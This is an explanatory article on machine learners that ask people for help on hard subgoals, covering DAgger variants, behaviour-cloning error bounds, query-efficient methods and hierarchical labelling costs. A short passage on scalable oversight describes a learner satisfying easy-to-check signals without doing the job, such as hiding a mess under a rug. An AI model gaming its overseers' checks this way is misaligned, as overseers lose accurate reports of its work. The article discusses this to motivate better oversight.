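# Asking People for Help on Hard Subgoals in Reinforcement and Imitation Learning

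## What is a focused request for human help?

In a focused request for human help, a machine-learning system asks a person for help with one part of a long task, usually the part where it fails most often. The system may be a robot arm, a simulated character or a language model that operates software. It learns most of the task from recorded examples or its own practice, and a person helps only where those have not been enough. Work on such requests comes mainly from robotics. It also draws on research into choosing which data to label, and on AI safety, where careful human judgement is too scarce to apply to everything a system does.

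### Learning a task with several steps

The *learner* is the system in training. The *teacher*, nearly always a person, answers the learner's requests. Training produces a *policy*, the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

Suppose a household robot has to wash a cup. It must find the cup, reach for the handle, grip it securely, wash it and set it on a shelf. Each of these five intermediate results is a *subgoal*. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, uses a similar example throughout.

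The robot can learn the errand by imitation. The teacher provides *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the teacher doing all or part of the task, often by steering the arm remotely. *Behaviour cloning* then trains the policy to give high probability to the recorded action in each recorded situation. Demonstrations can convey things that are hard to write down, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup. But they cover only the situations the teacher got into, and the learner's own small errors lead it into others.

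In *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns by trial and error instead. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy to raise its expected total reward. On a long task, the reward often comes only at the end, such as one if a clean cup stands on the shelf and zero otherwise. A robot that finds the cup, reaches it and drops it then gets the same zero as a robot that never moves. A *success label* on a single subgoal, which is the teacher's yes or no on whether the attempt reached it, is more informative. Software can sometimes supply this label. A camera may well show whether the cup has left the table, but whether the cup is clean is harder to check, so a person's verdict is more useful there.

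### Why a few steps matter most

A task that needs all of its subgoals succeeds only as often as its weak steps allow. The algebra is in Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, a study of robots that plug in cables and put earbuds into a charging case. If the policy completes subgoal $i$ with probability $p_i$ from the situations in which it usually starts that subgoal, then

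$$\Pr[\text{whole task succeeds}] \approx p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N .$$

The cup errand, with invented success rates, shows how lopsided this can be.

| Subgoal | Success rate once the robot gets that far | Failures here per 100 attempts at the whole task | Whole-task rate if this subgoal alone became perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cup | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Reach the handle | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
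| Grip the cup securely | 0.60 | 39.2 | 0.93 |
| Wash it | 0.98 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Set it on the shelf | 0.97 | 1.7 | 0.58 |

The five success rates multiply to about 0.56. About 44 of every 100 attempts fail, 39 of them at the grip. Raising the grip's success rate from 0.60 to 0.90 would raise the whole task's rate to about 0.84, while perfecting the other four subgoals would raise it only to 0.60. A subgoal like the grip, whose low success rate limits that of the whole task, is a *bottleneck subgoal*. It also reduces practice on later steps, since only 59 of every 100 attempts reach the sink. A teacher who responds with more demonstrations of the full errand spends most of the time showing the robot things it already does.

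Multiplying the rates is exact when each one is measured only on attempts in which every earlier subgoal succeeded. If someone instead tests the steps separately, for instance by placing the cup in the gripper and trying out the washing, the rates multiply correctly only if the subgoals are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the others. This independence easily fails in real tasks. A robot might hold the cup securely by the rim, which counts as a successful grip, and then be unable to set it down. Su and colleagues met this problem with the earbuds, which a robot could pick up in a pose that made insertion difficult. They extended the bottleneck backwards, so that the earlier step counts as a success only if it leaves things ready for the next one. The figure of 0.84 is therefore a forecast that assumes a better grip does not affect the washing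 and the placing. Retries also change the result. If the robot could try the grip once more after a miss, with the same odds, the grip would succeed 84% of the time and the errand 78%.

A mediocre overall success rate can also come from failures spread evenly across subgoals. Five subgoals with success rates of 0.89 each also multiply to 0.56, and perfecting any one of them raises the overall rate only to 0.63. Focused help is worthwhile when failures cluster at particular subgoals, which has to be checked for each task. Failures did cluster in the three tasks that Su and colleagues studied. A robot sorting toy bricks kept failing to close its gripper far enough, and 17 minutes of practice on that alone raised the share of bricks sorted in time from 54% to 82%. On the cable task, 29 minutes of practice at the insertion raised whole-task success from 50% to 95%. People had identified the bottlenecks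 beforehand by watching the robots fail, and three tasks are too few to show how common such clustering is.

### What a request has to settle

A *query* is a request from the learner to the teacher. Making one involves deciding which subgoal to ask about, when to ask, and what kind of help to request.

For the cup, the subgoal should be the grip, but the learner can't tell that from an overall rate of 0.56; it needs a record of where its attempts went wrong. It can ask for help before the gripper closes, when the teacher could still save the cup, or after the attempt, when the teacher has time to look at a recording. It can ask for a demonstration of a good grip or a success label on its own grip. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) also reviews learners that ask which of two attempts the teacher prefers, or which subgoal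 should come next. Judging an attempt is easier for a person than performing the task, and the paper describes one learner, trained on people's judgments, that outperformed those people at the task, although a judgment that a grip failed doesn't show the learner a better one.

A robot can get one of these decisions right and another wrong. It may ask about the right subgoal too late, after the cup has fallen. It may also ask early enough but request the wrong kind of help, such as a label when it has never gripped a cup and has no successful attempts to learn from.

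Learning methods also differ in who starts the exchange between teacher and learner. In *passive* learning, neither does. The teacher records a fixed set of demonstrations, and the learner has only those to learn from. In *interactive imitation learning*, the teacher corrects the learner in situations that the learner reaches, often through an *intervention*, a period when the teacher takes control.

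An intervention is *human-gated* when the person decides when it starts. The term comes from *HG-DAgger* (2018), in which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues taught a car to weave between simulated obstacles on a road. The human driver took over by turning the steering wheel and handed control back by pressing a button, and only the driver's actions in between went into the training data. This gives the driver long, uninterrupted control, which the researchers expected to yield better data. But the driver must watch the whole time, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

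In *learner-gated* interventions, called robot-gated in robotics papers, the learner decides when a person steps in. The learner in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls for a person in cases of *novelty*, meaning a situation far from anything in its training data, or *risk*, meaning a high estimated probability of failing from the present situation. The person sets a *query budget* in advance to limit how often the learner may call.

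The definitions in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) show that the two kinds of gate use different information. A person watching the robot can compare its next action with the one they would take. The learner has to decide whether to call without knowing what the person would do, so it must rely on a substitute, such as novelty or risk. If the substitute is bad, the learner will fail without calling for help in situations where a competent supervisor would have stepped in. Some systems have no gate. *BlenDAgger* (2026), for example, continuously mixes the person's corrections with the policy's actions.

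### Asking to learn and asking to finish

A robot can also ask for help just to complete its current task. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) concerns robots whose next step comes from a language model. The method turns the candidate steps into a multiple-choice question and computes which answers are plausible. If only one is, the robot proceeds; otherwise it asks a person. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may need to ask which bowl if there is more than one. The aim is for the robot and person together to reach a success rate the user chooses, with as little help as possible.

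Completing a task with a person's help is a sensible aim, but it differs from acquiring a skill. Suppose a person takes over the grip every time and never fails at it, so the cup errand succeeds 93% of the time. If the robot doesn't train on those grips, the success rate falls back to 56% as soon as the person is away, and the number of requests never declines. If the robot does train on them, its requests should become rarer.

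Hoque and colleagues used their learner's requests for help both to gather training data and to help it complete tasks after training. With a person available to help, the trained robot succeeded on every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task, but measuring what it had learned requires running it alone. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, similarly distinguish their method from most monitors that detect a robot's failures while it works. Researchers have mainly studied such monitors as safeguards that leave the policy unchanged, whereas Li and colleagues retrain the policy on the corrections that follow each alarm and measure its success without assistance.

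### Where the idea came from

The general principle predates its use in robots. In *active learning*, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm has plenty of unlabelled examples but limited access to an expert who can label them, so it picks the examples whose labels should help most. Clouse's "Ask For Help" framework of 1996 was an early version for tasks made of many actions. Its learner requested advice when it rated all its available actions about equally.

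The phrase "active imitation learning" goes back to *Active Imitation Learning* (Shon, Verma and Rao, 2007). The teacher in that paper was an agent that pursued its own rewards and had no particular reason to help, so Shon and colleagues had to work out both when to ask and when a request was likely to be answered.

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014; first published in 2009) describes a learner that requests help based on its confidence. The learner steered a car along a simulated highway and could keep its lane or move left or right. It paused and asked what to do when the situation was unusually far from every earlier demonstration, or when its confidence in its chosen action fell below a threshold computed from its past mistakes. Each demonstration was one correct action in one situation, and all the methods compared started from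 the same 300. When the teacher chose what to demonstrate, training stopped at 1,300 demonstrations and the car still spent 2.7% of its time in collision. The learner needed 504 demonstrations when it made the choice itself, and the car then spent 1.9% of its time in collision.

However, the learner could not ask about mistakes it made confidently. Collisions disappeared only when the teacher could correct errors after the fact. This took 547 demonstrations with corrections alone and 703 with corrections and requests combined. The experiment, which covers one simulated task, supports letting the learner choose when to ask, but it also shows that the teacher's corrections can matter more than the learner's requests.

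Active learning has to be adapted for such tasks, because a learner that chooses its own questions may choose pointless ones. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, give the example of balancing a bicycle. Once a fall is unavoidable, the learner may be highly uncertain about the right action, but no answer can help. A good question concerns a situation that a competent policy would meet. Judah and colleagues assumed a helpful teacher and let the learner ask about single situations, so that nobody had to perform the whole task. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, later applied the same idea of limiting the teacher's work to reinforcement learning. They observed that policies which play a game well tend to agree at its critical moments and differ elsewhere, which suggested using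 a limited number of queries at those moments.

AI safety researchers approached the problem differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that nobody has time to examine every result of a system's training in detail. Developers therefore rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible in an office that a robot has cleaned, and a learner can satisfy these signals without doing the job. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) restates it as training a reinforcement learner with sparse human feedback.

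One proposed framework is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, which the 2016 paper credits largely to an earlier informal essay by one of its authors. The learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or moments, but is judged on its performance across all of them. In the active version, it can request the reward where that would be most useful, and it should keep both requests and training time low. A learner that ignored the unlabelled episodes would learn very slowly. Ideally, it would use them to learn almost as fast as if every episode were labelled, partly by discovering simpler substitutes for the full evaluation and the conditions under which they hold. A cleaning robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that a check for visible dirt does nearly as well.

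The paper also argues that such a learner would have a reason to be open with people. If it hid a mess under the rug, the user's quick reaction, which it relies on to estimate the real reward, would become useless. This holds only if the occasional thorough inspection includes checking under the rug.

As a first test, the paper suggested simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, but it reported no results. It also listed hierarchical reinforcement learning as a separate approach to oversight. In this approach, a top-level policy sets subgoals for lower-level policies and rewards them for achieving those subgoals. A learner that asks a person for a success label on its weakest subgoal combines the two proposals.

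## When does asking beat learning from fixed data?

A teacher who answers questions must be available while the learner trains, whereas a teacher who records demonstrations can finish in advance. The usual argument for asking anyway is that behaviour cloning handles its own mistakes badly. Theoretical work since 2024 has weakened that argument for some tasks and strengthened it for others. The comparison depends largely on whether one measures the teacher's work in whole demonstrations or in single answers.

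### Compounding error

Suppose the teacher always brought the robot's hand to the cup from directly in front. The cloned policy makes a small error, and the hand ends up a centimetre too far left. No demonstration passes through that position, so the policy's next action is less reliable. That action may push the hand further left, where the demonstrations are even less relevant. This process is called *compounding error*.

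Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Call the situation at a single step a *state*. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that in the states the teacher visits, the learner's action differs from the teacher's with average probability $\varepsilon$. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon ,$$

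where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the teacher's. The learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

On a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001, a learner would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per attempt if mistakes had no aftereffects. If the first mistake spoils every step from then on, the learner loses about 4.9 steps per attempt, and on a task of 200 steps it loses about 19. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. The learner then errs in 10% of attempts and loses all 100 steps each time, an average loss of 10 steps per attempt, which equals the bound.

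### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the teacher's answers in the states that the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it as a loop:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy on the task and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the teacher which action they would take in each of those states.
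4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the simplest version, the teacher only labels the states, and the learner's own actions determine which state comes next. The teacher can also control some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy reaches states that later policies will never visit.

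After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu T$, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T\bar\varepsilon + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the task. The *recovery cost* $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot's hand is a centimetre off, a competent teacher corrects it in a step or two, so $\mu$ is small. If the robot has smashed the cup, the teacher can't recover at all. In that case $\mu$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

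The error $\bar\varepsilon$ also differs from the earlier $\varepsilon$. It is the average error of the best single policy available to the learner over all the states that the successive policies visited. Some of those states are strange, and if no available policy can match the teacher in all of them, $\bar\varepsilon$ will be large. The training method must also be *no-regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. The bound above assumes unlimited attempts in each round. With only a few attempts per round, the analysis by Ross and colleagues requires a number of rounds that grows with $\mu^2T^2$.

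DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests that included steering in a racing game with a human teacher. However, real corrections can fall short of the theory, and Gao and colleagues point out that adding them helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. DAgger can also mix teacher and learner control, but according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the two makes the system oscillate, and the teacher then struggles to give useful corrections. Human-gated methods avoid this problem.

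### A better guarantee for behaviour cloning

The contrast between $T^2$ and $T$ was long the standard theoretical argument for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of this gap came from the way researchers had analysed cloning. They studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is already used to train language models. It penalises a policy by $\log(1/p)$ when the policy gives probability $p$ to the teacher's action.

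Call the sequence of states and actions in one attempt a *trajectory*. Suppose the learner chooses among $B$ candidate policies, one of which is exactly the teacher's, and sees $n$ demonstrated trajectories. Let $R$ be the largest total reward an attempt can earn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by no more than

$$\frac{8R\log(2B/\delta)}{n} .$$

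The task length does not appear, although $R$ grows with it when every step earns a reward.

The proof considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. Until the learner and teacher first disagree, they choose the same actions and so meet the same states. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether one follows the learner's attempts or the teacher's. A policy that has matched all $n$ demonstrations will probably disagree with the teacher in at most about $(\log B)/n$ of new attempts, and each such attempt loses at most $R$. The older analysis used the demonstrations to limit the error per step, then assumed that every wrong step could ruin a whole attempt. Each part of that argument is right for some problems, but combining them exaggerates the loss, because a policy that errs once in a bad attempt has a per-step error $T$ times smaller than one that errs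 at every step.

The table compares the guarantees, without their constants, for an invented 100-step task. Each step earns up to one point, and one mistake lowers the total score by up to five points even if the teacher then takes over.

| Method and analysis | Limit on the shortfall after $n$ trajectories | Value in the example, in units of $(\log B)/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | $RT\log B/n$ | 10,000 |
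| DAgger | $\mu T\log B/n$ | 500 |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss | $R\log B/n$ | 100 |

DAgger's guarantee would be the best of the three only if a mistake cost less than one point.

### Why interaction cannot help in general

Foster and colleagues showed that asking does not, in general, allow a better bound than the improved one for cloning. For any method, passive or interactive, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which the expected shortfall is at least a constant times $T/n$. Mistakes are easy to recover from in these problems, with $\mu = 1$.

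Suppose one errand in $n$ involves a cup with no handle. There are two ways to hold it, and the robot loses a point at each of the errand's $T$ steps if it picks the wrong one. After $n$ errands there is a 37% chance that no such cup has turned up, in which case the robot has to guess when one does. A learner that asks questions is in the same position, because it has had no opportunity to ask about that cup.

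The lower bound also covers learners that choose which states to ask about. In Foster and colleagues' setting, the teacher labels every state the learner visits, and the bound holds even if the learner chooses each action based on the labels so far. A learner that asks about only some of those states gets no more information, so it can't do better in the same number of attempts.

In plain words, the result that cloning is as good as asking in general depends on these assumptions:

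- The learner is capable of representing the teacher's policy exactly.
- It uses one policy, with shared parameters, throughout the task.
- The teacher always takes the same action in the same state.
- The unit of cost is a whole trajectory, however many of its steps the teacher labels.

Foster and colleagues proved a similar result for a teacher who acts partly at random. The shortfall then shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but interaction still brings no general improvement.

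Foster and colleagues also found special cases where interaction does help. When the learner has a separate policy for each step, a version of DAgger replaces $R$ in the guarantee with the smaller $\mu$. The second case is a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any error is easy to repair at the second step. A passive learner has to copy that pattern, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair. In the third case, the teacher's answer in a state it never visits would identify which candidate policy is the teacher's. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks needs very few attempts, but DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't explore deliberately. They call the last two examples somewhat contrived.

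In their experiments, the teachers were trained networks that controlled a simulated walker or played an Atari game. As the tasks grew from 50 to 500 steps, the clone's shortfall stayed about the same for the walker and shrank slightly in the game. It grew on a language task that involved closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. Each learner had the same network design as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher's policy, but a robot that copies a person may not be able to represent the person's.

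### Counting single answers

Labelling all 100 steps of an attempt takes much more work than labelling one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore counted labelled states. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the attempt, asks the teacher for the right action there, and updates the policy before the next attempt. After $N$ answers, its shortfall is at most about

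$$\frac{\mu T\log B}{N} .$$

To compare this with cloning, let one interactive answer cost $C$ times as much as one recorded step of a demonstration. The price of $N$ answers would then buy $CN/T$ full demonstrations, for which the guarantee of Foster and colleagues is about $RT\log B/(CN)$. STAGGER has the better guarantee if

$$C \ll \frac{R}{\mu} .$$

In the task from the table, $R/\mu$ is 20, so asking has a clear advantage when an answer costs two or three times as much as a recorded step, but the advantage disappears when it costs about 20 times as much. If a single mistake can lose the whole reward, $\mu$ equals $R$ and the break-even price ratio is 1. Li and Zhang assume that an answer costs at least as much as a recorded step, so asking then has no advantage in theory. These figures come from comparing upper bounds without their constants, so they only roughly indicate the real break-even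 point.

The cup with no handle shows why the unit matters. If each label takes the same effort, a person can answer one STAGGER question in each of $nT$ attempts with the effort of giving $n$ full demonstrations. The unusual cup turns up in about $T$ of those attempts, but in only about one of the $n$ demonstrations. The labels within that demonstration all give the same information, so most of them are wasted. However, STAGGER requires the robot to make $T$ times as many attempts. Li and Zhang don't count attempts, which is reasonable in a simulator but often not on a physical robot.

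Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, with trained networks as teachers. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the two easier tasks, a hopping robot and a four-legged one. The results for the two-legged walker suggest that asking could still be worthwhile at a price ratio of about 3. The theory covers only discrete actions, but these tasks have continuous ones. People may also find isolated states harder to judge than networks do, and Li and Zhang note that a short burst of corrections might cost less than labelling each state separately. Evidence with human teachers comes from other work, such as Hoque and colleagues' comparison with behaviour cloning on a peg task.

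#### Starting from demonstrations

A learner that starts with no data wastes many of its questions. WARM-STAGGER, Li and Zhang's hybrid method, first discards every candidate policy that contradicts a set of demonstrations, then asks questions as STAGGER does. Its guarantee is close to the better of those it would get from demonstrations alone and from questions alone. The part of the guarantee based on demonstrations can be weaker by a factor of up to $T$, but Li and Zhang suspect a better proof would remove this factor.

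A hybrid learner, which uses both demonstrations and questions, can also do much better than a learner that uses only one of them. Li and Zhang give the example of an agent walking along a cliff edge, where a wrong step is fatal. Sometimes the agent drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong step takes it to a rest area, and it stays there until it learns how to leave. The teacher never enters the rest area, so cloning can't learn the way out, and it avoids getting stuck only if the demonstrations cover most of the slope. A learner that only asks questions keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much. The hybrid learner uses demonstrations to learn to stay on the edge, then needs only a few questions in the rest area to learn how to leave.

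In a simulation of a similar problem with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, starting with 800 demonstrated steps and then asking questions clearly did better than using only demonstrations or only questions at the same total cost. With only 200 demonstrated steps, the learner still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope safely. On the four walking and running tasks, a suitable mix of recorded steps and answers did better than either alone when an answer cost twice as much as a recorded step. The right mix varied, and the experiment did not produce a rule for choosing it in advance.

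### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

STAGGER chooses its questions at random. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) had the learner ask when it was unsure of the teacher's answer. Their method, SAGE, handles a stream of separate decisions. For each one, the learner compares its model of the teacher with others that also fit the answers so far. It takes the predicted best action if that action is far enough ahead that none of these models could plausibly change the choice, and otherwise it asks the teacher.

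The number of questions depends on how clear the teacher's preferences are. Their *margin* in a given situation is the gap in probability between their most likely answer and the next. A teacher who would answer "left" 80% of the time and "right" 20% has a margin of 0.6. For $B$ candidate models and any threshold $m$, the number of questions is at most about

$$U_m + \frac{d\log B}{m^2},$$

where $U_m$ is the number of situations with a margin of $m$ or less. The quantity $d$, the *eluder dimension*, measures how many situations in a row can still surprise a learner that knows the answers to the earlier ones. If the margin is always above some fixed $m$, the first term vanishes, and the number of questions hardly grows however long the stream continues. Lowering the margin from 0.6 to 0.1 makes the second term 36 times larger, apart from any change in $d$. For a finite set of models, $d$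 can be almost as large as $B$, so the bound may be too high to be useful for a flexible learner. Sekhari and colleagues proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

RAVIOLI, their version for tasks with many steps, applies the same rule at each step, with a separate model of the teacher for each. It needs clear margins only in the states that the teacher's best policy would visit. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who is usually confident on familiar roads but may not know what to do in a rare emergency. In tests on balancing a pole on a cart, their method matched learners that asked at every step, with far fewer queries.

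They also proved that when the teacher makes random mistakes, the number of demonstrations a passive learner needs can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the teacher's best action is always reasonably clear. For example, if a teacher picks the best action 90% of the time at each of 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the demonstrations will be free of mistakes. An interactive learner can work out the best first action from repeated answers, take it, and ask about the second step from there.

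This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' finding that interaction brings no general improvement even with a random teacher, because they want the learner to do as well as the teacher does, mistakes included. Sekhari and colleagues want it to do as well as the teacher would without those mistakes.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the learner matching the teacher's actions exactly throughout a trajectory. That is possible when each action is one of a few discrete choices, but a robot that sets a joint angle will nearly always be slightly off. If a deviation of a thousandth of a millimetre grew by 10% at each step, it would reach about 14 millimetres after 100 steps.

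Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that cloning can suffer this kind of exponential growth even on systems that look easy to control. In their examples, the effects of any disturbance die away quickly, with or without the teacher in control, and the teacher's policy is smooth and deterministic. Yet if the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it runs the task can be exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations. The proof uses two possible systems, each with a teacher whose policy would destabilise the other system. The learner has too little data to tell which system it faces. If it copies the demonstrations well, it will destabilise at least one of the two.

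The theorem has exceptions for policies that execute several actions at a time, for some kinds of randomised policy, and for demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. But Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the system itself may be unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so the worst case does not occur in every task.

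*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two alternatives to asking questions. The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and carries it out without reacting to new observations. This prevents a flawed policy from amplifying its errors at every step. If the system settles by itself, as a robot arm does when a low-level controller holds it to a target position, a sufficiently long chunk keeps the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations. On a simulated running task without this stability, chunking performed very badly.

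The second is *noise injection*, in which the system adds small random disturbances to the teacher's actions during a demonstration but records the actions the teacher intended. The data therefore include recoveries from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing such demonstrations with undisturbed ones. They proved that the resulting error grows at most in proportion to task length if the system and policies are smooth and the teacher can recover from disturbances. On the running task, one round of data collection with noise performed about as well as DAgger's repeated rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because its poor early policies led to unhelpful states.

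Noise injection still needs a teacher who responds to disturbances, but the teacher can finish in one session. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit very dexterous robots. They do not establish how much repeated questioning would improve on noise injection alone.

### When asking is likely to help

Taken together, the theorems and experiments favour asking under these conditions, not all of which have to hold at once:

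- The teacher can recover cheaply from the learner's mistakes, and an answer costs well under $R/\mu$ times as much as a recorded step.
- The learner can make many attempts cheaply and ask only a few questions in each.
- The learner reaches states that the demonstrations leave out, and has enough initial skill to get there.
- The teacher makes random mistakes when demonstrating, but their best action is usually clear.
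- Small deviations grow quickly, and neither action chunking nor noise injection is practical.

These theorems concern states and trajectories, not individual subgoals, which matters when a task has one bottleneck. The recovery cost $\mu$ is the worst case over the whole task, so a single step at which the cup can break weakens the guarantee for every other step. STAGGER also spreads its questions evenly over the attempt. If the grip takes up 5 of the errand's 100 steps, only about 5% of the questions will concern it, even if it causes nearly all the failures. Research on hierarchical imitation learning does include a theorem that accounts for the teacher's labels subgoal by subgoal.

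## How much effort is saved by asking only about failed subgoals?

Suppose the household robot drops the cup, and a teacher then labels all 100 steps of the errand. If the grip takes up five of those steps, the other 95 labels concern actions that were already good or that no longer mattered once the cup had fallen. In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) introduced *hierarchical guidance* to avoid this waste. The teacher first makes quick judgments about subgoals, then labels individual actions only where a subgoal failed. Under plausible assumptions about the effort each answer takes, this cuts the effort of labelling a failed attempt by about 70%. However, programs gave nearly all the answers in their experiments, so the evidence on human effort comes mostly from other studies.

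### Two levels of decision

The method splits the learner into two levels. The upper level is a *meta-controller*, which picks the next subgoal, such as gripping the cup, based on the situation. The lower level has a separate policy for each subgoal, which chooses the movements. When that policy finishes or runs out of time, the meta-controller picks again. Le and colleagues give the example of leaving a building, where the subgoals are to go to the lift, take it down and walk out.

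With this structure, the teacher can give four kinds of answer:

- a success label on the whole attempt
- *subgoal labels*, which name the right subgoal at each point where the learner chose one
- a success label on a single subgoal
- *action labels*, which give the right action at each step within a subgoal

A teacher can often look at where a robot ended up and tell whether it reached the lift, but labelling its route takes a separate judgment for every step.

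### The order of questions

Hierarchically guided DAgger applies DAgger at both levels. It starts with some demonstrations in which the teacher also marks the subgoals. Each later attempt then goes as follows:

1. The learner attempts the whole task.
2. The teacher judges whether the whole task succeeded. If it did, there are no more questions.
3. If it failed, the teacher gives subgoal labels for the whole attempt.
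4. The teacher goes through the learner's subgoals in order, for as long as the learner chose the right ones, and gives each a success label.
5. At the first failed subgoal, the teacher labels the actions within it and stops.
6. The learner retrains its meta-controller on all the subgoal labels, and retrains the failed subgoal's policy on the action labels.

When the robot drops the cup, the teacher gives five subgoal labels, passes "find the cup" and "reach the handle", fails the grip, and labels the grip's five steps. If each label or judgment counts as one unit of effort, the total is 13 units instead of 100. Judging the whole errand adds one unit in either case.

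The teacher ignores low-level errors after a wrong subgoal because they happen in situations that a competent policy would not reach. If the robot goes to the sink before picking up the cup, action labels for washing would teach it to wash a cup it isn't holding. That situation should stop occurring once the robot learns to choose the right subgoal. The same reasoning applies to errors after the robot drops the cup.

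Under this rule, the teacher gives no action labels for picking a fallen cup off the floor, because that always comes after the first failure. The subgoal labels can still teach the robot to return to the cup after a fall, but if drops remain common, the robot may also need to learn how to pick it up from the floor.

### The cost theorem

Le and colleagues compared their method with a *flat* version of DAgger, which ignores subgoals. In the flat version, the teacher also first checks whether the whole task succeeded, but after a failure the teacher labels every action.

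The analysis gives the learner a finite list of candidate policies, one of which matches the teacher exactly. The learner keeps every candidate that matches the teacher's answers so far and acts by majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the learner discards them. With 1,024 candidates, it can make at most 10 mistakes.

Suppose there are $B_1$ candidate meta-controllers, $G$ different subgoals, and $B_2$ candidate policies for each subgoal. The number of failed attempts that need labels is then at most

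$$L = \log_2 B_1 + G\log_2 B_2 .$$

After $K$ attempts, the teacher's total cost with hierarchical guidance is at most

$$K c + L\,(C_{\text{sub}} + H C_{\text{check}}) + (G\log_2 B_2)\,C_{\text{act}},$$

while for the flat learner the limit is

$$K c + L\,C_{\text{all}} .$$

Here $c$ is the price of judging a whole attempt, and $H$ is the largest number of subgoals in an attempt. $C_{\text{sub}}$ is the price of the subgoal labels for one attempt, and $C_{\text{check}}$ that of a success label on one subgoal. $C_{\text{act}}$ is the price of the action labels for one subgoal, and $C_{\text{all}}$ that of action labels for the whole attempt. Leaving aside $Kc$, which both learners incur, the ratio of the two limits is at most

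$$\frac{C_{\text{sub}} + H C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{act}}}{C_{\text{all}}} .$$

A task might have ten subgoals of ten steps each. If the effort of a label equals its length and each success label takes 1 unit, asking only about failed subgoals takes $(10 + 10 + 10)/100$, or 30%, of the effort of flat labelling.

The saving depends on how finely someone divides the task. The table applies the same prices to other ways of splitting 100 steps.

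| Division of the task | Subgoal labels | Success labels | Action labels | Share of flat labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 subgoals of 50 steps | 2 | 2 | 50 | 54% |
| 5 subgoals of 20 steps | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30% |
| 10 subgoals of 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30% |
| 20 subgoals of 5 steps | 20 | 20 | 5 | 45% |
| 50 subgoals of 2 steps | 50 | 50 | 2 | 102% |

When subgoals are very short, checking them takes as much effort as labelling everything. With ten subgoals of ten steps, the saving also disappears if judging whether a subgoal succeeded takes 8 units of effort instead of 1, which could happen if the teacher has to watch most of a recording.

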